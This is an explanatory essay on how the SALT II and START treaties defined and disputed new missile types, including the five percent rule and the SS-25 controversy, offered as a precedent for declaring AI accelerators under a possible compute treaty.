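# New-type notification, exhibitions and disputes under SALT and START as a model for disclosing AI accelerators

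## Why did missile treaties need rules about new weapons?

A new-type rule in an arms control treaty determines when a modified missile counts as a new type. The United States and the Soviet Union included such rules in SALT II, the second agreement from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, signed in 1979. They did so again in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, this time with declarations and inspections. Both treaties limited weapons by type, and both governments meant to keep improving their weapons, so the negotiators had to decide how much a weapon could change and still count as the same type.

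AI chips pose a similar problem for any agreement to limit them, because their makers release faster ones every year or two. No such agreement exists, and the missile treaties are the closest precedent.

### The missile and its payload

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that carries a nuclear payload from one continent to another. Its engines burn for a few minutes, then the payload coasts through space and reaches its target about half an hour after launch. SALT II (the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) sets the threshold for an ICBM at a range of 5,500 kilometres, which it gives as the shortest distance between the two countries' continental territories. The treaty covers submarine-launched missiles as a separate class.

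Nearly all of an ICBM is propellant. The speed a rocket can gain equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full weight to its empty weight. An ICBM has to reach about 7 kilometres per second, and its exhaust leaves at roughly 3, so the full missile must weigh about ten times as much as the empty one (e^(7/3) ≈ 10.3), and more to overcome gravity and air resistance. Designers manage this by stacking two or three stages, each with its own engine and propellant, and dropping each one as it burns out. The propellant may be liquid, which needs tanks and plumbing, or solid, which is stored ready to burn in the casing and suits a missile carried by truck. Switching between them means designing a new stage.

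Two weights matter for the treaties. Launch weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the weight of its payload, which consists of the reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back down through the atmosphere), the devices that release or aim them, and the decoys and other aids meant to get them past defences. Throw-weight worried military planners more, because a missile's owner can use it to carry one large warhead or several smaller ones.

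A missile with several warheads may scatter them around one target or send each to a separate target. Warheads that can be sent to separate targets are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). By May 1979 the Soviet Union had flight-tested its largest ICBM, known in the West as the SS-18, with ten reentry vehicles. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven, though it had deployed that missile with no more than three. Counting missiles alone therefore gives a poor idea of how many cities or silos a country can hit.

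### What the other side could see

In the 1970s, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. Each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which the treaties call national technical means. Under SALT II, each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. They also agreed not to put shelters over silos if the shelters would block the view.

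Satellites are good at finding silos and submarines but bad at showing how heavy the missile inside a silo is. To estimate that, analysts need data from test flights, especially telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to its own engineers as it flies. If a foreign listening post picks up readings of acceleration and fuel use, analysts can estimate the missile's weight and how heavy a payload it can carry. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where encryption impeded verification of the treaty, which left much room for dispute over when it did.

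Since nobody could look inside each silo, the parties counted by type. If a missile type had flown even once with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, all missiles of that type counted as MIRVed. If a country had tested one launcher of a given type with a MIRVed missile, every operational launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever it held. The parties also agreed to count every launcher at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a MIRV launcher. These rules tended to overcount, but they spared both sides an argument over each silo.

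### Replacement under an old name

Counting missiles by type works only if all missiles of a type are alike and stay alike. Suppose a treaty allows a country to keep a fixed number of missiles of an old type. The country builds a heavier missile with more warheads, puts it in the same silos, and keeps using the old designation. The declared number stays the same and satellite photographs look much the same, but the force is now several times more dangerous.

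The first SALT agreement, of 1972, froze the number of launchers and barred either side from turning launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the two delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its SS-11 missiles, a light type from the 1960s, with the SS-19, which had several times the throw-weight and up to six MIRVed warheads. The SALT II negotiators later set the line between light and heavy at the heaviest light missile then deployed, which was the SS-19.

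The agreed data in SALT II include a smaller example of this. On 1 November 1978 the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers, of which 576 were for MIRVed missiles. When the treaty was signed seven and a half months later, the total was the same, but 608 were for MIRVed missiles. The Soviet types in that category had flown with four, six or ten reentry vehicles, so the 32 additional MIRV launchers could hold missiles carrying between 128 and 320 in all. The change is visible only because the parties counted MIRV launchers separately, and such a count is useful only if the missile types it covers are well defined.

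Neither side would have signed a treaty that banned all improvements to missiles. Propellant deteriorates and guidance parts go out of production, so a government that could never alter its missiles would eventually stop trusting them. SALT II therefore has a one-sentence article permitting "modernization and replacement" within the treaty's limits. Treating every altered component as a new weapon would have made that article worthless, but the limits would also have been worthless if the owner's choice of name decided whether a missile was new.

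Names were an awkward way to identify missiles, even when both sides acted in good faith. The missile that Americans called the SS-19 was the RS-18 in the Soviet designation, and the treaty contains a list matching the two sets of names. The negotiators therefore defined a new type by its physical differences from missiles already tested, and they allowed each side one new type of light ICBM. The definition includes a margin of five percent for size and weight, measured from the older missile's values. A changed missile counts as a new type if it falls outside that margin, and otherwise as a variant of the existing type.

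### Four agreements and their legal standing

The agreements differ in legal force, which matters when one side accuses the other of breaking them.

| Agreement | Signed | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Interim Agreement on offensive arms) | May 1972 | In force from October 1972 for five years; both sides kept to it after it ran out |
| SALT II | June 1979 | Never in force; both sides observed it politically until the United States gave it up in 1986 |
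| START I | July 1991 | In force from December 1994 to December 2009 |
| New START | April 2010 | In force from February 2011; the parties extended it to 5 February 2026 |

Unlike SALT I and START I, SALT II never entered into force. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate never voted on it. Each government then said it would not undercut the treaty as long as the other showed the same restraint. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking this political commitment by testing the SS-25, which it said was a forbidden second new type of missile.

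New START, the last of the four treaties, relied less on missile types for one of its main limits. Under START I, each deployed missile counted as carrying an agreed number of warheads for its type. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that New START's ceiling of 1,550 applied to the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber. This is a better count, but it depends on inspectors being able to check the missiles in person.

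Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on schedule in February 2026. Nothing has replaced it. When President Trump met the Chinese and Russian leaders together in November 2026, the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The accelerator

An accelerator is a chip, or several chips in one package, built to do the arithmetic of AI. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, both in training, when a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) using large amounts of data, and in inference, when the finished model answers its users. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly. An accelerator is faster because it has thousands of small circuits working at once, each multiplying two numbers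 and adding the result to a running total.

A chip's peak arithmetic rate is the number of its multiply-add circuits, times two operations each, times the number of clock cycles per second. The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data, so halving the bits commonly doubles the rate. The H100, released by the American firm Nvidia in 2022, has a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. A seller and a treaty inspector could therefore quote correct figures for the same chip that differ by a factor of two.

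Peak rate is also only an upper limit, because the circuits have to get their numbers from memory. Both the memory's capacity (how much it holds) and its bandwidth (how fast data come out) matter. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. To keep its circuits busy with 16-bit numbers, it must do nearly 300 operations on each byte it fetches. Some work allows that, but writing text for a single user does not, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every word or fragment of a word.

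An H100 can read a 70-gigabyte model from memory about 48 times a second, which limits its output to about 48 fragments of text a second. Nvidia's later H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate, but its 141 gigabytes of memory can be read at 4.8 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 69. The H200 is therefore over 40 percent faster on this task, but the two chips would look identical if compared only by arithmetic rate.

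Finally, the speed of the links between chips strongly affects how much computing a stock of them can do together. Developers train large models on thousands of accelerators at once, which must continually pass partial results to each other. Chips wait for those results when the links are slow, but a big cluster with fast links works almost like a single machine.

### What a compute treaty would count

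A compute treaty, meaning an international agreement to limit or monitor AI computing power, could count accelerators one by one, as SALT counted launchers. But chips differ so much in speed that a plain count would be a poor measure of computing power. The obvious fix is to give each type of chip a rating, multiply it by the number of chips of that type, and add up the results. Published proposals differ in what they would limit and what they would require states to declare, but any scheme that assigns one figure to a whole type of chip would have the same problem as the silos.

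Suppose a state is allowed accelerators with a combined rating of 100,000 and owns 100,000 older chips, each rated 1. Over two years it replaces them with a successor that is three times as fast, but keeps the old name and rating in its declarations. The register still shows 100,000, although the true total is 300,000. A threefold gain is ordinary for this industry. Nvidia's H100, for example, has about three times the 16-bit rate of the A100, which the company introduced two years earlier.

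Product names can mislead even when nobody intends to cheat. Nvidia first sold the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, then sold a version with 80 gigabytes and higher bandwidth under the same name. It gave the H200 a new name, although its peak arithmetic rate is the same as the H100's. A treaty that relied on product names would treat the two A100s as one type and the H100 and H200 as two, and in neither case would the name show whether the chip's rating should change.

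The pace of chip releases is harder to deal with than the chips' names. SALT II, which was meant to last six and a half years, allowed each side one new type of light ICBM. A chipmaker releasing one generation every two years, which is slow by recent standards, would bring out three in that time.

### No such treaty is in force

As of late 2026, no treaty in force limits AI compute. The nearest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The official wording from both capitals commits them to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary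 Scott Bessent added that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not list a limit on chips among the subjects (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month did not change this. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent described an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Britain has so far only proposed that the G20 countries agree on an AI compact during its presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global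 action*.

Even the incident channel would need a definition of a reportable incident before it could work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

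Export controls do exist. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China on 16 November 2026, and Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington alone writes these rules and can change them. They set no limit on American chips, and they don't give China the right to learn what Nvidia will build next or the United States the right to learn what Huawei will.

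## When did SALT II count a changed missile as a new type?

The United States wanted SALT II to limit new types of missile to slow the race to build better weapons, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Such a limit needs agreed measurements, and the dispute over the SS-19 shows what can happen without them. SALT I didn't specify how large a missile had to be to count as heavy. On 26 May 1972, the last day of the negotiations, the American delegation stated unilaterally that the United States would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree, having argued throughout the talks that the agreement didn't need a definition.

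The largest light missile in service was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic metres. The SS-19 that replaced it had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study critical of how Washington had handled Soviet compliance. The study also reports that the United States had given notice of a 70-cubic-metre threshold, though the formal statement contains no number. The SS-19 was a heavy missile by the American standard, but the Soviet Union had never accepted that standard.

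*Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1979) reprints a July 1979 State Department account, which concluded that the SS-19's size did not violate SALT I. The Heritage Foundation conceded that the new missiles violated the spirit of the agreement as Americans understood it, but not its letter. Sidney Graybeal, who had represented the United States on the treaty's consultative commission, recalled that people in Congress had asked him whether the SS-19 at least violated the agreement as the administration had presented it to them. He told the senators that only the agreed language bound the Soviet Union and that unilateral statements could not be relied on.

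SALT I did contain one physical limit, which barred either side from enlarging a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. Because a silo's volume depends on the square of its diameter, a 15 percent increase in depth adds 15 percent to the volume, the same increase in diameter adds 32 percent, and both together add 52 percent. Paul Nitze, an American delegate, said that a side could not use the full 15 percent in both dimensions. American officials had assumed that the limit would keep a much larger missile out of the SS-11's silos. The Soviet Union put the SS-19 in them anyway, and US intelligence found no silo enlarged beyond the limit. SALT II capped the growth in a silo's volume at 32 percent and added a rule for the missile itself.

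Measuring the missile was much harder than measuring the silo. Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator who opposed SALT II, reported that the SS-19 first flew in early 1973 and that American analysts took until early 1975 to estimate its size and throw-weight confidently enough to question Moscow (Humphrey (1980), in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*). A test of volume alone would also have missed most of the change from the SS-11 to the SS-19, which was about 45 percent larger by volume but had several times the throw-weight.

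### One new missile each

The framework for SALT II that the two governments agreed in 1974 already included limits on new types of weapon, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Carter administration first proposed to ban new types of ICBM. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides agreed to allow one each, according to the Washington Post. The United States wanted to use its exemption for the MX, a large missile with ten warheads. The Soviet Union could use its exemption for a missile with one warhead or several. Both governments promised not to flight-test a second new type.

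Article IV(9) of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* prohibited both sides from flight-testing or deploying any type of ICBM that had not flown by 1 May 1979, except for one new type of light ICBM per side. "Light" meant no heavier than the SS-19 in either launch weight or throw-weight.

Article IV(9) prohibited each side from flight-testing a second new type of missile, but not from designing or building one. The treaty's ban on missiles heavier than the SS-18, by contrast, covered development as well. A ban on flight tests was easier to verify because other countries can observe a test flight but usually can't observe design work. In 1986, American officials said that developing a second new missile, the single-warhead Midgetman, did not violate the treaty because it was far from its first flight.

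The article applied only to ICBMs. Both sides could introduce new submarine-launched missiles, within limits on their weight and number of reentry vehicles.

### The five percent test

An agreed statement attached to the treaty defined a new type of ICBM as one that differed from the missiles flown by 1 May 1979 in any one of six respects. Any change in the number of stages, or in whether a stage burned liquid or solid propellant, made a missile a new type. So did an increase or decrease of more than five percent in length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight.

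Take an invented missile that first flew in 1970. Its owner now wants to replace it with an improved version.

| Test | Older missile | Changed missile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 3 | 3 | None |
| Propellant | Solid in all stages | Solid in all stages | None |
| Length | 18.0 m | 18.7 m | 3.9% |
| Largest diameter | 1.70 m | 1.75 m | 2.9% |
| Launch weight | 36.0 t | 37.5 t | 4.2% |
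| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,060 kg | 6.0% |

The changed missile passes five of the tests but fails on throw-weight, so it is a new type. If the designers cut the payload by 10 kilograms, the difference in throw-weight falls to exactly five percent. The missile is then a variant, and the owner may build as many as the treaty's other limits allow.

Suppose the owner later wants to raise the throw-weight again, from 1,050 to 1,100 kilograms. The resulting missile would count as a new type because its throw-weight would be ten percent above that of the missile that had flown by May 1979, even though it would be less than five percent above the current version's. If the treaty had instead allowed a five percent increase over the most recent version, three rounds of improvement could have added nearly 16 percent, and further rounds could have kept adding more.

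The figures were hard to determine. Humphrey pointed out that American estimates of the volume of Soviet ICBMs were reportedly uncertain by about ten percent, and asked how anyone could then verify a five percent change. He described the rule slightly wrongly, since it had no test of volume. A missile that grew by five percent in both length and diameter would gain nearly 16 percent in volume. But his objection holds for launch weight, because most of an ICBM is propellant, so an error in estimating its volume produces a similar error in estimating its weight. For the older missile in the table, a ten percent error would be 3.6 tonnes, twice the five percent margin of 1.8 tonnes. Some errors would affect both missiles equally and cancel out in a comparison, but this helps less if one missile flew in the 1960s and the other in the 1980s, because different radars and listening posts would have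 tracked them.

An owner that stayed inside the margin also did not have to report that it had modified a missile, or say which older missile it was using as the baseline. The other side had to notice the new version in flight and work out the owner's baseline for itself.

### How the treaty froze the permitted type

The one new missile allowed to each side had no baseline from before May 1979, and its design was likely to change during testing. Without a further rule, a government could have tested a small missile and a large one and called them both its one new type. The negotiators therefore let the design settle over a series of test flights and then froze it:

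1. At the first launch, the owner had to notify the other side promptly of the date. Every later missile of the type had to have the same number of stages as this one, with the same kind of propellant in each.
2. The freeze came at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment began if that was earlier. The owner had to report this date too.
3. Over the last twelve launches up to the freeze, no two values for length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight could differ by more than ten percent.
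4. After the freeze, each of these had to stay within five percent of the value established at that point. The missile also could not carry more reentry vehicles than it had flown with by then, and never more than ten.

Suppose the owner of the invented missile, instead of making small improvements, uses its allowance for a new one with a throw-weight of about 1,200 kilograms. If it decides to deploy the missile after 20 test flights, the freeze comes at launch 20 and the ten percent rule covers launches 9 to 20. If the throw-weights with a full payload on those launches range from 1,150 to 1,240 kilograms, the spread is just under eight percent and the owner has complied. A single full-payload flight at 1,100 kilograms among those twelve would have broken the rule. The first eight launches could have varied more, since only the number of stages and the kind of propellant were fixed by then.

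If the value established at launch 20 is 1,200 kilograms, later missiles must stay between 1,140 and 1,260. The treaty did not explain how to set that value. It could be the figure for the last missile tested or an average over several. An owner who claimed 1,240 kilograms, the highest figure in the series, would raise its upper limit to 1,302. The two notices would not settle which value was correct, because they had to give only the launch dates, not the missile's measurements.

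### Lighter payloads

Under a strict five percent rule, removing warheads from a missile could have made it light enough to count as a new type, even though arms controllers would normally welcome the removal. The treaty therefore made an exception for missiles with fewer reentry vehicles or decoys than the largest number their type had flown with. The exception applied to existing types and to the one new type.

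The invented missile's 1,200-kilogram throw-weight might consist of three 250-kilogram reentry vehicles, a 350-kilogram device for releasing and aiming them, and 100 kilograms of decoys. The owner may deploy the missile with one reentry vehicle, which cuts the throw-weight by 42 percent to 700 kilograms. It may also load less propellant if it has removed reentry vehicles or decoys as well. But if it keeps all the reentry vehicles and decoys and designs a release device that is 100 kilograms lighter, the throw-weight falls by over eight percent and the exception does not apply. The missile would then count as a second new type, and the treaty allowed only one.

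The negotiators also had to decide where the rocket ended and the payload began, because an owner could otherwise have shifted weight from one to the other on paper. The treaty counted a device that aimed a single reentry vehicle towards throw-weight only if it could add no more than 1,000 metres per second to the vehicle's speed, since a more powerful device was in effect another rocket stage.

### Was the rule only a gesture?

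Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, described the rule in 1986 as only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had hoped to obtain, the Washington Post reported.

There is a good case for his view. None of the six tests concerned accuracy, although a more accurate missile is much better at destroying silos. A country could install a new guidance system or a more powerful warhead, or move the missile from a silo to a truck, without creating a new type, as long as the missile's size, weight, stages and propellant stayed within the rule. (Other provisions limited the number and weight of reentry vehicles, and a protocol banned the deployment of mobile ICBMs until the end of 1981.) Each side also kept the right to build the new missile it had been planning.

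However, if both sides had followed the rule, it would have seriously restricted designers who wanted to replace missiles from the 1960s. Humphrey wrote in 1980 of five new Soviet ICBMs that American intelligence would have to assess. Article IV(9) would have allowed only one of these to be a new type. The others would have had to stay within five percent of missiles that had already flown.

Graybeal agreed that a treaty needs clear definitions, but he warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a very specific limit can invite the other side to design around it. He preferred general language for some obligations, such as the ban on deliberate concealment, because it left the United States more room to challenge Soviet behaviour. Under the five percent rule, designers could plan for a difference of 4.9 percent. But the vaguer approach had already failed with the SS-19. Both sides had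 at least agreed to the five percent figure, whereas the Soviet Union had not accepted the American view of what "heavy" meant.

### A data memorandum without measurements

The agreed data that accompanied SALT II gave the number of weapons on each side on 1 November 1978. The main figures were these:

| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
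| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

SALT II set an overall ceiling of 2,400 weapons, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Anyone could work out from the table that the Soviet Union would have to give up 254 weapons to reach the lower ceiling, and the United States 34. The consultative commission was to update the figures at its regular sessions.

The memorandum's figures could not be used to apply the five percent rule because they did not include the length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight of any missile. The memorandum also did not divide the launchers by missile type, so it recorded 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers without showing how many were for the SS-19. Elsewhere, the treaty identified the SS-19 as the heaviest light ICBM and the SS-18 as the heaviest ICBM of all, but it gave no weight for either.

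This explains a disagreement about what SALT II had accomplished. The State Department said the negotiators had agreed on a clear line between light and heavy missiles. Humphrey called this "absolutely false", because the two sides had no agreed data on the SS-19's weights. The definition was clear, but each side had to apply it using its own figures. The Soviet Union could weigh its missile, while the United States had to estimate the weight from test flights.

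Graybeal said that the Soviet government regarded secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. The United States also had secrets to protect, because presenting its own estimate of a Soviet missile's weight could reveal how much its listening posts had picked up. Such estimates depended on telemetry, which Graybeal expected to be among the most sensitive subjects in any dispute over SALT II. Neither government could therefore easily prove a figure to the other.

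A country that changed a missile could therefore choose afterwards which older missile to use as the baseline, and claim any weight for that older missile. When the Soviet Union began testing the SS-25 in 1983, it said the missile was a modernised SS-13, a type from the 1960s. No document that both governments had signed recorded the SS-13's weight.

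## Was the Soviet SS-25 a forbidden second new type?

The Soviet Union first flight-tested the SS-24, a medium-sized solid-fuel ICBM with ten warheads, in October 1982. It first flight-tested the SS-25, a small solid-fuel ICBM with one warhead, from the Plesetsk test range on 8 February 1983. *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25* (Timbie, 1985), a briefing for the State Department's second-ranking official, compared the SS-24 to the American MX and the SS-25 to the much smaller Minuteman II. The official passed it on to the Secretary of State with a note that there was "considerable confusion on this subject".

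Moscow told Washington that the SS-24 was the one new type SALT II allowed it. This notice has no firm date. It is usually dated to October 1982, which is when the missile first flew, but American officials were already objecting to the SS-25 as a second new type in early 1983, so they had probably received the notice by then. A history by the Federation of American Scientists, a group that lobbies on arms control, lists a failed SS-25 launch on 27 October 1982 (Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM*), but that is so close to the SS-24's first flight that it may be a mix-up. The exact date of the SS-25's first flight does not affect the case, because both missiles first flew well after the treaty's cut-off of May 1979.

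The Soviet government at first gave no explanation of the SS-25. When the United States asked, it said the missile was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). The SS-13 first flew in 1965, and the Soviet Union deployed only 60 because of problems with its motors and guidance.

The SS-13 was an obscure missile to modernise, but it was the only baseline that would have worked. The SS-25 had three solid-fuel stages, so it could only be a variant of an older ICBM that also had three. The Soviet Union had tested two of those, the SS-13 and the SS-16, and SALT II banned the SS-16 by name. Because the SS-25 matched the SS-13 in stages and propellant, whether it was a new type depended on the four measurements. Timbie reported that the United States based its objection on one of them, throw-weight.

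### The American findings

The American position hardened over four years:

| Date | Finding on the new-type rule |
|---|---|
| March 1983 | No firm evidence of a violation |
| January 1984 | Probable violation |
| February 1985 | Violation, by testing |
| December 1985 | Violation, by testing and deployment |
| March 1987 | Violation, by development and deployment |

In March 1983, after American agencies had reviewed the first test, President Reagan said it was hard to have "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. The Federation of American Scientists wrote a year later that officials still admitted they knew too little about the SS-13 to make a direct accusation. The SS-25 had flown only four or five times by then. The American surveillance ships in the Bering Sea, near where the test warheads came down, were reportedly out of action for at least one flight.

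In February 1985, Reagan dropped the word "probable" from the finding. His directive, published as the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), based the firmer finding on "convincing evidence" from two years of tests. The additional flights would have improved the American estimate of the SS-25, but not the estimate of the older missile it was compared with, which depended on what American sensors had picked up in the 1960s.

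Moscow held to its position in June 1985, saying "There exists no second new type of a Soviet strategic missile," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. The first SS-25 regiment went on duty on 23 July.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced the deployment in October and called it an "unquestionable violation" of Soviet assurances (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*). The Soviet Union had itself told the United States about the deployment earlier that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*, and Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, said officials had long expected it. A Soviet spokesman did not deny that the missiles were there, but said that no deployment had taken place "that could be considered a breach of SALT II" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies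 Violations of SALT II Pact*).

The White House made its December finding in a second directive with the same title as February's, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985). It considered the deployment a further violation, in addition to the tests. It also accused the Soviet Union of hiding which launcher the SS-25 belonged to during testing. SALT II prohibited such concealment because its counting rules depended on matching missiles to launchers.

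### A violation either way

The American case rested on more than throw-weight. Officials said that the SS-25 was a second new type, and that even if it was only a modernised SS-13, it violated a rule for existing missiles with a single warhead.

If a missile had one reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the rule required the reentry vehicle to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. Without such a rule, a country could have deployed a missile with a small reentry vehicle and a lot of spare lifting capacity, then added more reentry vehicles of the same kind after leaving the treaty. If one reentry vehicle takes up half the throw-weight, a second would use the rest and leave nothing for the aiming device. A country could get around this with lighter reentry vehicles, but it would have to flight-test them, and the other side could watch the tests.

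American intelligence reportedly estimated that the SS-25's reentry vehicle made up 40 to 50 percent of the missile's throw-weight. The administration therefore argued that accepting the Soviet explanation would only replace one violation with another. It had reached this conclusion in January 1984 and repeated it in both 1985 directives.

This was a good argument, but its second half was weaker than its first. At 50 percent, the top of the reported range, the missile would have complied. A compliant missile would have appeared to be at 45 percent if its reentry vehicle had been estimated only about five percent too light and its throw-weight only about five percent too heavy. Even a figure of 40 percent would have required errors of only about 11 percent each. The Federation of American Scientists also doubted that the shortfall mattered, since two reentry vehicles of 40 percent each would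 leave only a fifth of the throw-weight for everything else.

The Soviet Union could also have argued that the SS-25, as a modernised SS-13, fell under a separate, looser rule for single-warhead missiles without an aiming device. The SS-13 had no such device, but the SS-25 did, so the argument was doubtful, and Moscow did not pursue it.

The Soviet Union instead said that the reentry vehicle weighed more than half the throw-weight, and implied that its engineers had flown a lighter package of instruments in place of the real one. The Federation of American Scientists thought that there had been too few flights to rule this out. But if the explanation was true, the missile's throw-weight had to be greater with the real reentry vehicle than in the tests. If a test missile carries 1,000 kilograms, including a 450-kilogram instrument package, the other 550 kilograms stay the same when the real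 reentry vehicle goes on. That vehicle must then weigh at least 550 kilograms to make up half the total, which brings the throw-weight to at least 1,100 kilograms, ten percent more than in the test. If the instrument package weighs only 400 kilograms, the throw-weight has to rise by at least 20 percent. The Soviet answer to the second charge therefore implied that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by even more, which was the subject of the first charge.

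### Akhromeyev's answer

In June 1986, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, answered that Washington had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's, the Washington Post reported. The United States rejected his technical arguments. He could have strengthened them by disclosing the two throw-weights, but he did not.

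His claim about the SS-13 was hard to dismiss on the evidence then available. The United States had never obtained complete data on the missile's launch weight or throw-weight, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Soviet Union made the same point in private talks. The Federation concluded that the SS-25 could not count as a violation without conclusive evidence of a difference above five percent. That standard would give the benefit of the doubt to a side that had kept its old missile secret.

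The Federation suspected that the Soviet negotiators had anticipated this. After the two delegations had settled on the five percent rule in 1978, the Soviet side suddenly proposed applying it only to increases in size, which would have allowed any number of new missiles smaller than the old ones. American analysts thought at the time that Moscow wanted room for an additional missile, and the Federation suggested that the neglected SS-13 had later provided it. The Federation faulted the American negotiators for not listing which Soviet missiles could be modernised.

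The programme's dates fit this suspicion but don't prove it. Moscow approved development of the SS-25 on 19 July 1977, before the five percent rule existed, so the designers could not have initially aimed for a margin around the SS-13. But when the Soviet delegation was negotiating the rule, its government was already developing a missile that would need to satisfy it.

### Which telemetry could a country encrypt?

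Telemetry would have been the best way to measure the SS-25. A test missile radioed data to the ground on 40 to 60 channels, and the Soviet Union had been encoding some of them since the mid-1970s. American negotiators were slow to raise the issue because their government, to protect its intelligence secrets, had forbidden them to say the word "telemetry". For several years they tried to restrict the encoding as a form of deliberate concealment, until a Soviet negotiator used the word himself.

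The United States expected the Soviet Union to refuse a complete ban on encryption, so it settled for a ban on encryption that "impedes" verification. American officials conceded in 1979, and again in 1986, that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call".

A simplified calculation shows why. As a missile's last stage burns out, analysts can find its remaining mass by dividing its thrust by its acceleration. With a thrust of 60,000 newtons and an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, the remaining mass is 1,500 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for 500 kilograms, the payload is 1,000. If the channel showing engine pressure is encrypted and analysts overestimate the thrust by ten percent, they will calculate a total of 1,650 kilograms and a payload of 1,150, which is 15 percent too heavy.

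The owner could argue that verification was still possible, because radar tracking and past experience with similar engines gave a decent estimate, and the other side could reply that such an estimate was too imprecise to apply a five percent rule. The other side could also have named the channels it needed, but this would have revealed how its analysts worked and which channels the owner should encrypt next time. The treaty didn't list the channels that had to stay unencrypted, so neither side could prove that its reading was correct.

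The Soviet Union sharply increased its encryption of missile telemetry around 1981. Ralph Earle, the American negotiator, believed it did so because the United States had made clear it would not ratify the treaty. American officials said in 1986 that encryption was heaviest on the SS-25. Reagan's public report to Congress the following year called the encryption "extensive", while the secret version of the same text, the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, called it "almost total".

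If the secret version was accurate, it is hard to see how the Soviet Union complied with the encryption rule, even on a generous reading. But breaking that rule did not prove a violation of the new-type rule. The missing data supported the encryption charge but also made it harder to establish that the SS-25 was a forbidden new type.

### How much error could the charge survive?

The following calculation is illustrative, because the United States did not publish the errors in its two estimates. The measured ratio of the missiles' throw-weights depends on both:

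measured ratio = true ratio × (1 + error for the SS-25) ÷ (1 + error for the SS-13)

The comparison exaggerates the increase most when the SS-25 estimate is too high and the SS-13 estimate is too low, which is what Akhromeyev said had happened. If neither error exceeds ten percent, the measured ratio is at most 1.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.22, times the true ratio. The treaty allowed a true ratio of up to 1.05, which could then be measured as high as 1.05 × 1.22, or about 1.28, so only a measured ratio above that would prove a violation.

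| Largest error on each missile | Measured ratio needed to prove a rise above 5% | True ratios compatible with a measured 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.16 | 1.36 to 1.66 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.23 to 1.83 |
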